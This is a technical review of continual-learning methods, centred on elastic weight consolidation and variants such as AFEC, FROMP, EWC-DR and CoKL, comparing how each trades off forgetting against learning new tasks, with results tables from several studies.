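*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compress and reconstruct MRI scans. The model was pretrained on data from a large British health study, then trained on four domains in turn: healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric imaging, and brain tumours. The domains differed in research centres and kinds of scan, so this is closer to adding new clinics than new individuals. The paper compares fine-tuning, EWC and its own parameter-isolation method, Graph-Blueprint Pruning, which freezes the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier domains.

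The forward transfer scores below are in decibels of PSNR, which rises as a reconstruction gets closer to the original scan.

| Version | Fine-tuning | EWC | Graph-Blueprint Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan at a time | 2.68 | 1.97 | 2.58 |
| Two scans at a time | −0.31 | 4.07 | 1.60 |
| Trained on two, tested on one | −0.91 | 3.14 | 0.45 |
| One at a time, background included | 5.10 | 5.57 | 2.94 |

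EWC did worse than fine-tuning in the first version and better in the other three, although the third reuses the models from the second. When measured by structural similarity instead, EWC had negative forward transfer in the first three versions and did worse than fine-tuning in the first and last.

The positive scores partly reflect weak reference models. Each score subtracts the result of a separate model trained on the same domain. For neurodegenerative disease with two scans, that model reached only 6.85 decibels, a typical error of 0.45 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A uniform mid-grey image would have an error of at most 0.5. Mamalakis and colleagues warn against reading much into gains over such references.

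However, all three methods share the same references, so a weak reference cannot explain why EWC beat fine-tuning by 4.4 decibels with two scans. This is EWC's best result in either study, but it comes from a single order of domains with only three transitions, and the advantage did not last. After training on tumours, EWC reached 13.0 decibels on tumour scans, compared with 21.2 for fine-tuning, and its performance on the earlier domains also collapsed. A penalty strong enough to destabilise training might explain both failures. Mamalakis and colleagues think the penalty was too weak to protect the old domains, but that doesn't explain the poor result on the new one.

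They also tested how useful the trained models' features were for patients from elsewhere. On scans from several Latin American countries, classifiers using EWC's features and fine-tuning's features both distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 72.4% accuracy. In predicting survival after brain surgery, EWC scored 44% and fine-tuning 59%, but that test included only 49 patients.

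When the scans included the empty background around the head, EWC failed in a different way. Its final round of training, on tumour scans, had essentially no effect, and it scored 19.3 decibels on those scans both before and after. That score helped give EWC the highest forward transfer of the three methods before training, but it was the lowest of the three after training, when fine-tuning reached 24.5 and Graph-Blueprint Pruning 22.8.

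## Does forgetting less make later tasks easier to learn?

Later tasks are often easier to learn with methods that reduce forgetting, provided the learner can still change when a new task arrives. However, most of the evidence comes from methods that store old data. EWC gave a small gain on a short sequence of tasks, but in a study with longer sequences, models trained with EWC became harder to adapt as tasks accumulated.

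### Scoring the features alone

Chen and colleagues think that retention and forward transfer seem to conflict only because earlier studies measured new learning with the restrictions still in place. Continual World did this, and EWC got a negative forward transfer score. Such a score doesn't show that the network lacked useful features for the new task.

A penalty can preserve a network's useful features and still make new tasks harder to learn. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained a network on ImageNet, then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. With the penalty strength λ set to 8,000, EWC preserved the features for earlier tasks better than any other method they compared, as measured by how well a new linear classifier performed on those features. But it was the worst at learning the three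 new tasks, with accuracies of 42%, 38% and 79%, compared with 57%, 55% and 89% for fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues ran their few-shot probe of frozen features on several image-classification benchmarks, then checked whether the methods that forgot least also had the best few-shot accuracy. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was mostly above 0.5, but it was weaker on a benchmark built from CIFAR-100's superclasses, which are groups of related classes. Features with less forgetting were also more diverse and separated classes better.

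This is decent evidence that retention and transfer go together, but weaker evidence that retention causes transfer. Most of the methods use stored data from old tasks. Replaying that data reduces forgetting, but it also trains the network on a wider variety of images, which could improve the features by itself. A weight penalty adds no such variety, so we can't assume it brings the same benefit.

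Chen and colleagues ran a small test of EWC, on Split CIFAR-10 only. Compared with fine-tuning, EWC improved the forgetting score from −32.1 to −22.0 and raised accuracy with ten examples per class from 71.6% to 74.3%. The error ranges for accuracy overlap, so EWC may have helped modestly or not at all. The result is still evidence against the idea that EWC badly damages the features, at least over a short sequence.

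They also expect the relationship to reverse when tasks are negatively related, so that what helps on one task hurts performance on the next. If a texture indicates a healthy plant in one task and a diseased plant in another, a model that has forgotten the first task may learn the second from fewer examples.

### When retention comes at the expense of learning

A cleaner test compares two learners that learn in exactly the same way, except that one never forgets. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) built such a pair in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They fine-tuned a network on nineteen tasks of five image classes each and saved a copy after every task. The other learner, an "ensemble", feeds the features of all the saved copies into one linear classifier, so it keeps everything the fine-tuned network learned.

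They then tested the features on a twentieth task, which neither learner had trained on, by fitting a new classifier to its full training set. The last column below shows how much accuracy on this task improved over a network with random weights. The figures are averages over five ways of dividing the classes into tasks.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Gain on the unseen task |
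|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.0% | 24.9 points |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 points |
| LwF | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| MAS | 79.2% | 25.9 points |
| Replay, 20 examples per class | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 points |

The ensemble's lead of nearly 12 points is the best support for Chen and colleagues' claim, because the two learners differ only in what they have kept. (The ensemble also has many more features to work with, but it still did better when Hess and colleagues compressed them.)

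MAS, the only weight penalty in the comparison, forgot less than fine-tuning but gained only one point more on the unseen task, well within the margin of error. Hess and colleagues suggest that MAS learned less to begin with, and its accuracy just after learning each task was about 7 points lower. LwF, which penalises changes in outputs, kept more knowledge while learning almost as well as fine-tuning, and its features were clearly better. So retaining knowledge seems to help later learning if it doesn't interfere much with learning each task, but weight penalties often interfere a lot.

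PackNet forgot nothing but had the worst features for the unseen task. Hess and colleagues think PackNet's use of separate parameters for each task makes what it learns for one task less useful for another.

They also looked at what a fine-tuned network keeps. For each of the first nine tasks, they trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. Just after the first network trained on the task, its features were 12 to 23 points better for that task than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the difference was at most 2.3 points, so nearly everything that survived was something the other tasks also taught. This may be why fine-tuning does reasonably well at forward transfer despite forgetting so much, since knowledge that many tasks share is also the most likely to help with the next one.

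A method can also protect a network's features so thoroughly that they stop improving. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five further groups of 100. After each stage, they froze the features and fitted a new classifier to all 1,000 classes. With five of the seven continual-learning methods they tested, accuracy hardly changed from the first stage to the last, even though a network trained on all the classes so far improved at every stage. One of the five, AFC, works much like EWC. It estimates how important each channel is and limits how much the important ones change. Training on each new group of classes did little to improve AFC's features for that group.

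These methods still beat fine-tuning, the usual baseline, because fine-tuning's features got worse in the same test. A method can therefore beat fine-tuning by preserving what the network knew at the start, without adding anything that makes later tasks easier.

### What happens over longer sequences

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, tested how few-shot learning changes as a sequence goes on. They compared fine-tuning, EWC, A-GEM and three methods that store old examples, on five sequences:

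- five pairs of handwritten digits
- CIFAR-100 in ten random groups of ten classes
- CIFAR-100 in twenty random groups of five
- CIFAR-100 in its twenty superclasses, so that the tasks have less in common
- twenty versions of a digit task, each rotated about 20° further than the last

The researchers saved the model after every task and tested each saved model on every task in the sequence, past and future, first with no examples and then after training on 1, 2, 5 or 10. For a sequence of twenty tasks, this meant 2,000 tests. The extra training took ten gradient steps, and they do not mention using a regularisation penalty during it.

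On the five pairs of digits, EWC adapted well to future tasks. On the longer sequences, its accuracy on future tasks after ten examples was poor. On the sequence of twenty random groups, this accuracy fell steadily after the first few tasks, while fine-tuning and the two main replay methods improved slightly.

EWC's most awkward result is on the rotated digits. After eighteen tasks the digits have turned full circle, so the last two tasks closely resemble the first two. Every method except EWC adapted better towards the end of the sequence, even though EWC is meant to remember the early tasks.

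Accuracy on a task just after full training on it, the standard measure of plasticity, was almost the same for all the methods, which makes EWC's decline on future tasks harder to explain. On CIFAR-100, unequal tuning of the few-shot test probably did not cause the decline, because EWC and fine-tuning used the same learning rate for adaptation. But Inamdar and colleagues used one penalty strength, λ = 10, for all five sequences and did not decay old importance weights. A version of EWC with decay might decline less.

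EWC did do well on their measure of how quickly a model adapts. Let $l_k$ be the error after $k$ examples, up to a maximum of $K$. The measure rescales the errors so that the worst counts as 1 and the best as 0, then averages them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\int_0^K \frac{l_k - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}\,dk.$$

On the twenty random groups of CIFAR-100 classes, EWC and fine-tuning had the best (lowest) scores on future tasks. But because of the rescaling, the score doesn't measure how accurate the model becomes. A model whose error drops from 0.80 to 0.60 after one example and then stays there scores 0.05. A model whose error falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.30 over ten examples scores 0.50, which is much worse, although it ends with half the error. EWC can therefore score well despite its poor accuracy.

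### Forgotten tasks can come back

Inamdar and colleagues also found that much of the forgetting was easy to reverse. After the model was fine-tuned on later tasks, its accuracy on old ones was often close to chance. In the sequences they reported, training on five examples brought it close to its previous best and to the accuracy of the replay methods. The same amount of training helped much less on tasks the model had never learned, so it must have kept something from the old ones.

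Psychologists use the term "savings" for faster learning of something the learner seems to have forgotten. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) reported a similar pattern. Direct tests showed complete forgetting, but a test of how well the model could relearn the task showed that it had retained knowledge. The size of the effect depends on what relearning is compared with. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that some studies use the model's own first attempt, and others use a model that never saw the material.

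In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain one way that a model can lose access to knowledge it still has. They trained a language model on facts about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it only on facts about new people, with answers from the same range as the second group's. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued without that group, and later declined slowly.

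The collapse happens because early updates push the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the first group's answers but barely changes how its facts differ from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to obscure those too, and the normalisation layers cause further training to undo it. The slow decline comes from small, separate changes to individual facts that accumulate. Subtracting the shared shift from a small transformer eliminated the collapse.

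Their experiments included no penalty, but the result suggests a possible problem for EWC. Both kinds of change increase the loss on old data, so a penalty designed to keep that loss low would resist both. EWC may therefore limit new learning partly to prevent a drop in old-task performance that would have reversed itself, or that a few examples could have repaired.

### Practising on future tasks

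Relearning old tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at learning new ones. None of the six methods made models adapt markedly faster as they gained experience, so Inamdar and colleagues tried to train this ability directly. Their method, foresight meta-learning, prepares the model before each new task as follows:

1. Take five examples per class from each of the next three tasks (or only the next task, for the five pairs of digits).
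2. Train a temporary copy of the model briefly on each task's examples.
3. Measure how well each copy does on other examples from its task.
4. Adjust the original model's weights so that the copies would have done better.
5. Train the adjusted model on the next task in the usual way.

In symbols, the adjustment in step 4 is

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+L} \mathcal{L}_i\big(U_k(\theta_t)\big),$$

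where $U_k(\theta_t)$ is the copy after training on $k$ examples of task $i$, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its loss on other examples of that task, $L$ is the number of tasks ahead, and β sets the size of the adjustment. This supplies what the objectives of EWC and its relatives lack, a term that depends on later data.

The learner previews upcoming tasks by staying up to three tasks behind the incoming data. This delay could hurt performance when data drift quickly, because the model in use would not yet have been trained on the newest tasks.

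For most methods, the practice improved accuracy on tasks beyond the preview, measured after five examples. It usually worked better than fine-tuning on the previewed examples, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit. It sometimes improved performance on old tasks too. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, however, it lowered accuracy on future tasks, probably because those tasks share too little for practice on one to help with another.

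EWC benefited only slightly on the rotated digits, the sequence on which Inamdar and colleagues compared versions of the method in detail. This may be because the temporary copies trained with EWC's penalty switched on, so the model was being trained to learn under that restriction rather than freely from a few examples.

### Why the two studies disagree about EWC

Sequence length probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' favourable result for EWC comes from Split CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to split into tasks, and Inamdar and colleagues' comes from five pairs of digits. EWC's decline on longer sequences began after the first few tasks, so a short test could easily miss it. *NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) also shows mathematically that, for a simplified series of tasks, a network of fixed size becomes steadily less plastic under EWC as tasks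 accumulate.

However, their result concerns learning with the penalty in place. If Inamdar and colleagues switched the penalty off for the few-shot tests, accumulated importance weights could not have slowed adaptation directly, so the cause must be the network weights that EWC training produced.

The two studies also differ in which weights can change. Chen and colleagues freeze the features and train only a new classifier, which tests what the features contain. Inamdar and colleagues take gradient steps from the saved model and don't mention freezing anything. If all the weights can change, their test also depends on how readily those weights respond to training. A network could have good features and still adapt badly in ten steps, for example because it has lost plasticity.

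The results from Hess and colleagues give this explanation some support. After nineteen tasks, MAS's frozen features were about as good as fine-tuning's, without the large deficit that EWC showed on long sequences. But MAS is a different penalty from EWC, and their classifiers had a full training set to learn from. A better test would be to freeze the features of Inamdar and colleagues' later EWC models and fit new classifiers. If those classifiers worked well, the problem would be the weights rather than the features.

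The more relevant result in practice depends on whether the learner can drop its penalty. In the building-site example, the company that wants to detect gloves can drop it. If the company trains only a new classifier on frozen features, Chen and colleagues' results are more relevant. If it fine-tunes its whole copy of the model, Inamdar and colleagues' results are more relevant, and a model with a long history of EWC may be a poor starting point.

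The original team still needs to detect hats and vests, so it could drop the penalty only by training a separate copy of the model for each new kind of equipment. It would then have to store several models and know which one to use.

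## Can the penalty be changed so that forward transfer improves?

Some changes to the penalty help a model learn new tasks, and two methods, AFEC and FROMP, have achieved this with about as much forgetting as EWC. There is much less evidence that any change improves performance on later data before the model trains on it, because most of the studies didn't measure this in a useful way.

Lowering the penalty weight λ also helps a model learn new tasks, but it increases forgetting. A modified penalty is therefore an improvement only if it does better than EWC could with a different λ.

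### Better importance weights

Liu and Chang think EWC performs poorly because it misjudges which weights matter. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. In their formula, the importance of the weights $w_k$ that produce the logit $z_k$ for class $k$ is the average over the old data of

$$(p_k - y_k)^2 \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2,$$

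where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 60%, the first factor for that class is 0.16. At 99% it is 0.0001. By the end of training, the model is confident about most of its training examples, so importance comes mainly from the few it is unsure about. The weights behind its surest answers get little protection. Liu and Chang call this gradient vanishing.

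Using the true labels causes part of the problem. The exact Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. In the 99% case, this gives 0.0099, which is 99 times the value calculated with the true labels.

MAS has a different fault, which Liu and Chang call redundant protection. It gives the weights for a class more importance the further that class's logit is from zero, in either direction. A class with a very negative logit has almost no chance of being the model's answer, so small changes to that logit hardly matter. MAS still heavily penalises changes to that class's weights, which could make new tasks harder to learn for no benefit.

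Liu and Chang's repair, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit while computing the importance weights. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake, so the correct class gets a large gradient. Using CIFAR-100 images from a single class, Liu and Chang added up the importance of the last-layer weights for each class. With EWC-DR, the total was 41.4 for the correct class and 11.1 for the next highest listed class, compared with 25.5 and 18.1 for MAS and 0.22 and 0.14 for EWC.

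Reversing the logits doesn't always avoid redundant protection. After the reversal, the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to nearly 1. If one wrong class has a much lower logit than all the others, it gets most of that probability and about as much importance as the correct class.

The most striking result is a rise from 27.0% to 60.9% on CIFAR-100. The network learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five. The score is its accuracy on all the classes seen so far, measured after each stage and averaged. This score depends heavily on retention, so a network that reached 75% on the first 50 classes and then learned none of the later ones would still average 52%. When Liu and Chang divided the classes into ten equal groups, the rise was smaller, from 27.9% to 46.0%.

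A second experiment reports old and new tasks separately. A pretrained model learned four tasks that combine images and text:

| Task, in order | Just after learning: EWC | EWC-DR | At the end: EWC | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 67.9% | 67.7% | 18.7% | 33.6% |
| Statements about pairs of photographs | 72.9% | 72.8% | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| Whether an image supports a sentence | 74.6% | 74.6% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
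| Common sense about scenes | 59.3% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 59.4% |

EWC-DR forgot much less but learned new tasks no better. It also showed no sign of zero-shot transfer. The forgetting score in this experiment depends on the accuracy on each task before training on it. The published figures imply that this accuracy was 50% for the second task and 33% for the third under both methods, which is no better than guessing.

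### Deliberate forgetting

If old knowledge conflicts with a new task, remembering it precisely makes the new task harder to learn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, therefore weaken the old knowledge on purpose, an idea they took from research on forgetting in fruit flies. EWC uses the posterior after task A as the prior for task B. AFEC mixes that posterior with the original prior from before any training:

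$$p_m(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D_A)^{1-\beta}\, p(\theta)^{\beta}.$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary EWC, and with β = 1 it discards task A completely. The training loss that follows from it is EWC's loss plus one more term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_e \sum_i F_{e,i}\,(\theta^*_{e,i} - \theta_i)^2.$$

To get the last term, AFEC first trains a second set of weights on task B alone, with no penalty, reaching a solution $\theta^*_e$ with Fisher information $F_e$. The main network then trains on B with one penalty pulling it towards the old solution and another pulling it towards this new one. The coefficient $\lambda_e$ rises with β. AFEC discards the second set of weights after each task, so it needs no extra long-term storage, but it has to learn every task twice.

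Wang and colleagues measured what the network's features were worth for a later task. They arranged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 around a circle and trained a network to predict the angle of each image's class. The second task put the classes in different positions, so it conflicted with the first. They then froze the features and trained a new output layer on a third task, which used the first arrangement again but rotated. These are the accuracies on the third task:

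| Network | Fine-tuning | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 38.9% | 35.9% | 40.9% |
| VGG11 | 80.4% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 84.3% | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| ResNet10 | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.8% |

AFEC did better than fine-tuning with all four networks, while EWC did worse with all of them, even though remembering the first task helps with the third. These results are some of the most direct evidence that changing a weight penalty can improve forward transfer, although the researchers built these tasks to conflict.

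On six sequences of image-classification tasks, AFEC's final average accuracy was 0.8 to 3.5 points higher than EWC's. The gains were largest on the three sequences based on CIFAR-100, at 3.1 to 3.5 points. Backward transfer on those three was about the same for both methods, so nearly all of the gain must come from learning each task better when it is first trained. AFEC also did better on a sequence of fifty handwritten-character tasks, averaging 83.0% to EWC's 76.5%. Wang and colleagues report that AFEC had the best zero-shot transfer too, but that score is hard to interpret because each task had its own output layer, which is untrained until the task begins.

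AFEC's gains were larger on Atari games, where agents learned eight games in turn, in three orders. It improved the learning of each new game by an average of 35%, 51% and 28% over EWC. However, a network starting from random weights did 2.2, 1.4 and 1.7 times as well as fine-tuning in the same three orders. If EWC learned the games no better than fine-tuning, AFEC would still do worse than a network starting from random weights in two of the three orders.

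### Penalising outputs at stored examples

FROMP, Pan and colleagues' method, penalises changes in the network's outputs on stored examples instead of changes in its weights. This could help in cases like the earlier example, where task A depended only on the sum of two parameters and EWC stopped far short of a perfect joint solution. A penalty on outputs would let training reach that solution, because the output for A stays the same along the path to it.

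After each task, FROMP keeps the examples that the network is least certain about. For two classes, it ranks them by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The chosen examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes. Training on the next task then minimises

$$N\,\bar\ell_t(w) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{s<t} d_s^\top K_s^{-1} d_s,$$

where the first term is the loss on the new task's $N$ examples, τ is the penalty strength, and $d_s$ lists the changes in the predictions for the stored examples of task $s$. The matrix $K_s$ describes how uncertain the previous model was about those predictions and how they vary together, so the penalty is stricter where that model was more certain.

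The main test was Split CIFAR, the sequence of six CIFAR tasks described earlier. Forward transfer is again measured relative to networks trained on a single task, and the margins are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Final average | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 71.6% | 0.17 ± 0.9 | −2.3 ± 1.4 |
| VCL with stored examples | 67.4% | 1.8 ± 3.1 | −9.2 ± 1.8 |
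| FROMP | 76.2% | 6.1 ± 0.7 | −2.6 ± 0.9 |

Separate networks for each task averaged 73.6%, and joint training on all tasks reached 78.1%. FROMP closed more than half of that gap, while EWC did worse than the separate networks.

FROMP stored 200 examples per task, or 4% of the images in each CIFAR-100 task. Storing examples probably doesn't explain its success by itself, since VCL also stored them and did badly. However, that comparison is weak evidence because Pan and colleagues suspect that VCL's training procedure works poorly in convolutional networks. Comparing FROMP with plain replay of the same examples would be more informative, but they didn't include that comparison.

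The comparison also omits fine-tuning. The first task has ten times as many images as each later one, so any network that starts from the weights learned on that task may have an advantage over one trained from scratch. FROMP clearly transfers more than EWC, but fine-tuning alone might have produced part of its 6.1 points.

The details of the method mattered less than the basic idea. A version without $K_s$ averaged 75.6% accuracy, close to the full method. The choice of examples mattered only when there were few of them. With ten per task, choosing the uncertain ones averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 45% for choosing at random.

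### Penalties for large models

Storing a Fisher value and an old copy of every weight takes a lot of memory for a large pretrained model. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

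*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applies EWC to these corrections, which saves memory and computation. The method, EWC-LoRA, is meant to reduce forgetting. The paper reports that the method's Fisher estimates become less accurate as the sequence of tasks gets longer, although re-estimating them with some stored data helps. It also reports that on ImageNet-R (art and other renditions of ImageNet objects), EWC-LoRA learned new tasks less well than methods that give each task its own module. The paper leaves domain-incremental learning, where the task stays the same and the inputs change, to future work, although this setting is the most relevant to a model that must cope with new data distributions.

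Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers. They often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's distribution over answers and that of an earlier reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this penalty into three parts:

$$D(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi) = D(\text{rates of correct answers}) + Z_{\text{ref}}\, D(\pi^+_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi^+) + (1 - Z_{\text{ref}})\, D(\pi^-_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi^-).$$

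Here $Z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of answering correctly, and the plus and minus signs mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers. The first term pulls the model back towards its old success rate, and the last term preserves its old mistakes. The paper's method, CoKL, uses only the middle term, so the model keeps its old mix of correct solutions and can change everything else.

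The difference can be large in theory. Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the penalty coefficient is 1. The best policy under the full penalty is right only 55% of the time, while the best policy under CoKL is always right. This calculation assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same questions.

In the main experiment, three sizes of Qwen3 model were trained on mathematics and then on general chat. The penalty was applied to separate data, consisting of up to 512 stored maths questions and the model's earlier answers. CoKL therefore needs some old data, as FROMP does. Each pair below gives average maths accuracy in %, which measures retention, followed by a chat score from a separate reward model, which measures new learning.

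| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Penalty on all answers | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

With the smallest model, the full penalty lowered the chat score by about 6 points, and CoKL recovered all of that while retaining slightly more mathematics. With the two larger models, the full penalty lowered the chat score little or not at all, so CoKL had little to recover. Its advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 points there could be noise, as the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs.

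Restoring part of the constraint gave the idea some further support. When the researchers added a term that pushed the maths success rate back up whenever it fell below its old level, the smallest model's chat performance dropped by 8% and its maths didn't improve.

The direction of the penalty also made a large difference. The table uses forward KL, which penalises the new model for losing any answer that the reference model might give. Reverse KL mainly penalises the new model for giving answers that the reference model would rarely give. With reverse KL, the 4-billion-parameter model was worse at both mathematics and chat than with no penalty.

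All these chat scores were taken after training on chat. The experiment did not measure zero-shot transfer or how well the final models would learn a third task.

### Pulling weights towards zero

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero rather than towards an earlier solution, so it doesn't protect old knowledge. But it can keep a network easier to train, as can a pull towards the initial random values.

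In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety. The usual weight decay is 0.1. The last column shows the best value for the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best setting for pretraining loss | Best setting after fine-tuning |
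|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that learned the new tasks best was not the one with the lowest pretraining loss, so a developer who chooses a model by pretraining loss may get one that adapts less well. The best setting was lower for the model that trained longest, and it may be lower still for models that train on far more data.

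The one-parameter model from earlier can't explain this benefit, because in that model a pull towards zero would make the lag grow as the optimum moved away from zero. The benefit must come from something the model leaves out, such as how readily a large network's weights respond to training. Han, Bordt and colleagues found that weight decay reduced overfitting and made the network's features easier for a linear classifier to use.

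These experiments cover only one shift, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the main results cover only performance on the new tasks. Weight decay may well make forgetting worse. The paper cites earlier work in which weight decay helped language models forget benchmark questions that had leaked into their training data.

### Which repairs change the trade-off?

Each value of λ, the penalty strength in EWC, gives one combination of retention and new learning, and these combinations form a curve. A modified penalty changes the trade-off if it achieves a combination beyond that curve.

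FROMP's penalty appears to improve forward transfer. On Split CIFAR, FROMP forgot roughly as much as EWC but learned each new task about 6 points better. Lowering λ might have brought EWC closer on new tasks, but it would probably have increased forgetting. Unlike EWC, FROMP has to store old data.

AFEC is harder to judge. In the earlier two-parameter example, setting both λ and $\lambda_e$ to 1 moves the protected parameter 17% of the way to B's optimum, compared with 9% for EWC with λ = 1. But EWC with λ = 0.5 ends at the same point. When losses are quadratic and the Fisher information matches their curvature, AFEC's extra term only gives the new task's loss more weight, so EWC can reach the same solution with a smaller λ.

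In real networks, AFEC seems to do more than weaken the penalty. On the CIFAR-100 sequences, Wang and colleagues tried several values of λ for EWC and kept the best, and AFEC still beat EWC by at least 3 points with the same λ. If AFEC only weakened the penalty, EWC should have done about as well with one of the lower values. AFEC did have an extra setting to tune, which gives it a small advantage.

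Much of EWC-DR's success may come from a stronger penalty. In the CIFAR-100 measurements above, its importance weights were more than a hundred times larger than EWC's, so with a similar λ, EWC would have had almost no penalty. Liu and Chang report a search over λ for EWC-DR, in which accuracy peaked at a λ between 10,000 and 20,000 and then declined, but not for EWC. On the image-and-text tasks, EWC-DR reduced forgetting without impairing new learning. This looks like a real improvement, but it could also mean that EWC's penalty was so weak there that strengthening it did not impair new learning.

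CoKL changed the trade-off for the smallest model but made little difference for the larger ones. We can't place weight decay on the trade-off curve without measurements of retention, but a developer could still combine it with a penalty that protects old knowledge.

None of these studies tested data that drift steadily over time. Unlike foresight meta-learning, none of the repairs adds a term for later data. In the one-parameter model with a steady trend, AFEC with λ and $\lambda_e$ both at 1 would halve the lag that EWC's constant penalty causes, but it would still be behind fine-tuning. FROMP would have a similar problem if the correct answers changed, because it would hold the network to its old answers on the stored examples.

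## Which method should one choose?

The choice depends mainly on whether the model will be used on its old distributions again. If it will only be used on new ones, fine-tuning is the best starting point. If the old ones will return, replay is usually best when the developer is allowed to keep old data, and parameter isolation works well when the current task is identified for the system. A weight penalty makes most sense when old data can't be kept and the current task isn't identified. Even then, the usual way of setting the penalty's strength favours models that barely learn.

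### What the model will face

The building-site system has to check hats, vests and footwear every day, so its old tasks keep recurring. A model that predicts next month's web text may never have to predict pages from 2013 again, so forgetting them matters only if the old knowledge helps with future data.

The choice also depends on how the data change. A developer with several periods of past data can train a separate model on each and test it on the others. In the one-parameter model, the squared error between periods $k$ apart is $k^2v^2$ under a steady trend, $ks$ under a random walk and $2\sigma^2$ if the optimum only fluctuates. Real losses won't follow these curves exactly, but if the error keeps growing with the gap, strong penalties are risky. If it stays flat, a penalty or a long replay window could help.

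Privacy rules or contracts may prohibit storing old data. EWC then has an advantage, because it needs only two extra numbers per weight: the old value and the importance. Replay needs stored examples, though often not many. Periodic retraining needs nearly all the data and the most computation, and the model goes out of date between rounds. However, retraining without someone's data is the surest way to remove that data's influence from a model.

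Online EWC, SI and PackNet also require information during training about when one task ends and another begins, whereas plain replay doesn't. Buzzega and colleagues point out that tasks in real applications often overlap. PackNet also requires the task to be identified when the model is in use.

If the tasks are few and the system can tell them apart, the simplest solution is to save a separate copy of the model for each. With LoRA, this takes little storage even for large models, because the developer saves only a small correction for each task. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used corrections with about 100 million parameters for a robot model with 7 billion, so each copy would add about 1.4% to the model's size. Adding separate weights for each task came within two percentage points of fine-tuning's final success rate on all three of the paper's main task sets, with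 no forgetting, but it transferred nothing from one task to the next.

### Why replay leaves the weights free

Replay adds a loss on old examples, so the weights can change freely as long as the model still handles those examples correctly. In the earlier example, where task A depended only on the sum of two parameters, replay would therefore let training reach the joint solution that EWC missed, as would FROMP's penalty on outputs.

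Dark experience replay, the method of Buzzega and colleagues, stores the network's outputs along with the examples and minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in M}\left[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $M$ is the store, $z$ is the list of class scores the network gave example $x$ when it was stored, $h_\theta(x)$ is the current list, and α sets the strength. The formula contains no old weights. The scores contain more information than a label, such as which other digits a particular 2 resembles.

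Replay shares FROMP's weakness when the right answers change. But the developer can delete or relabel the outdated examples, and there is no comparable way to correct an importance weight.

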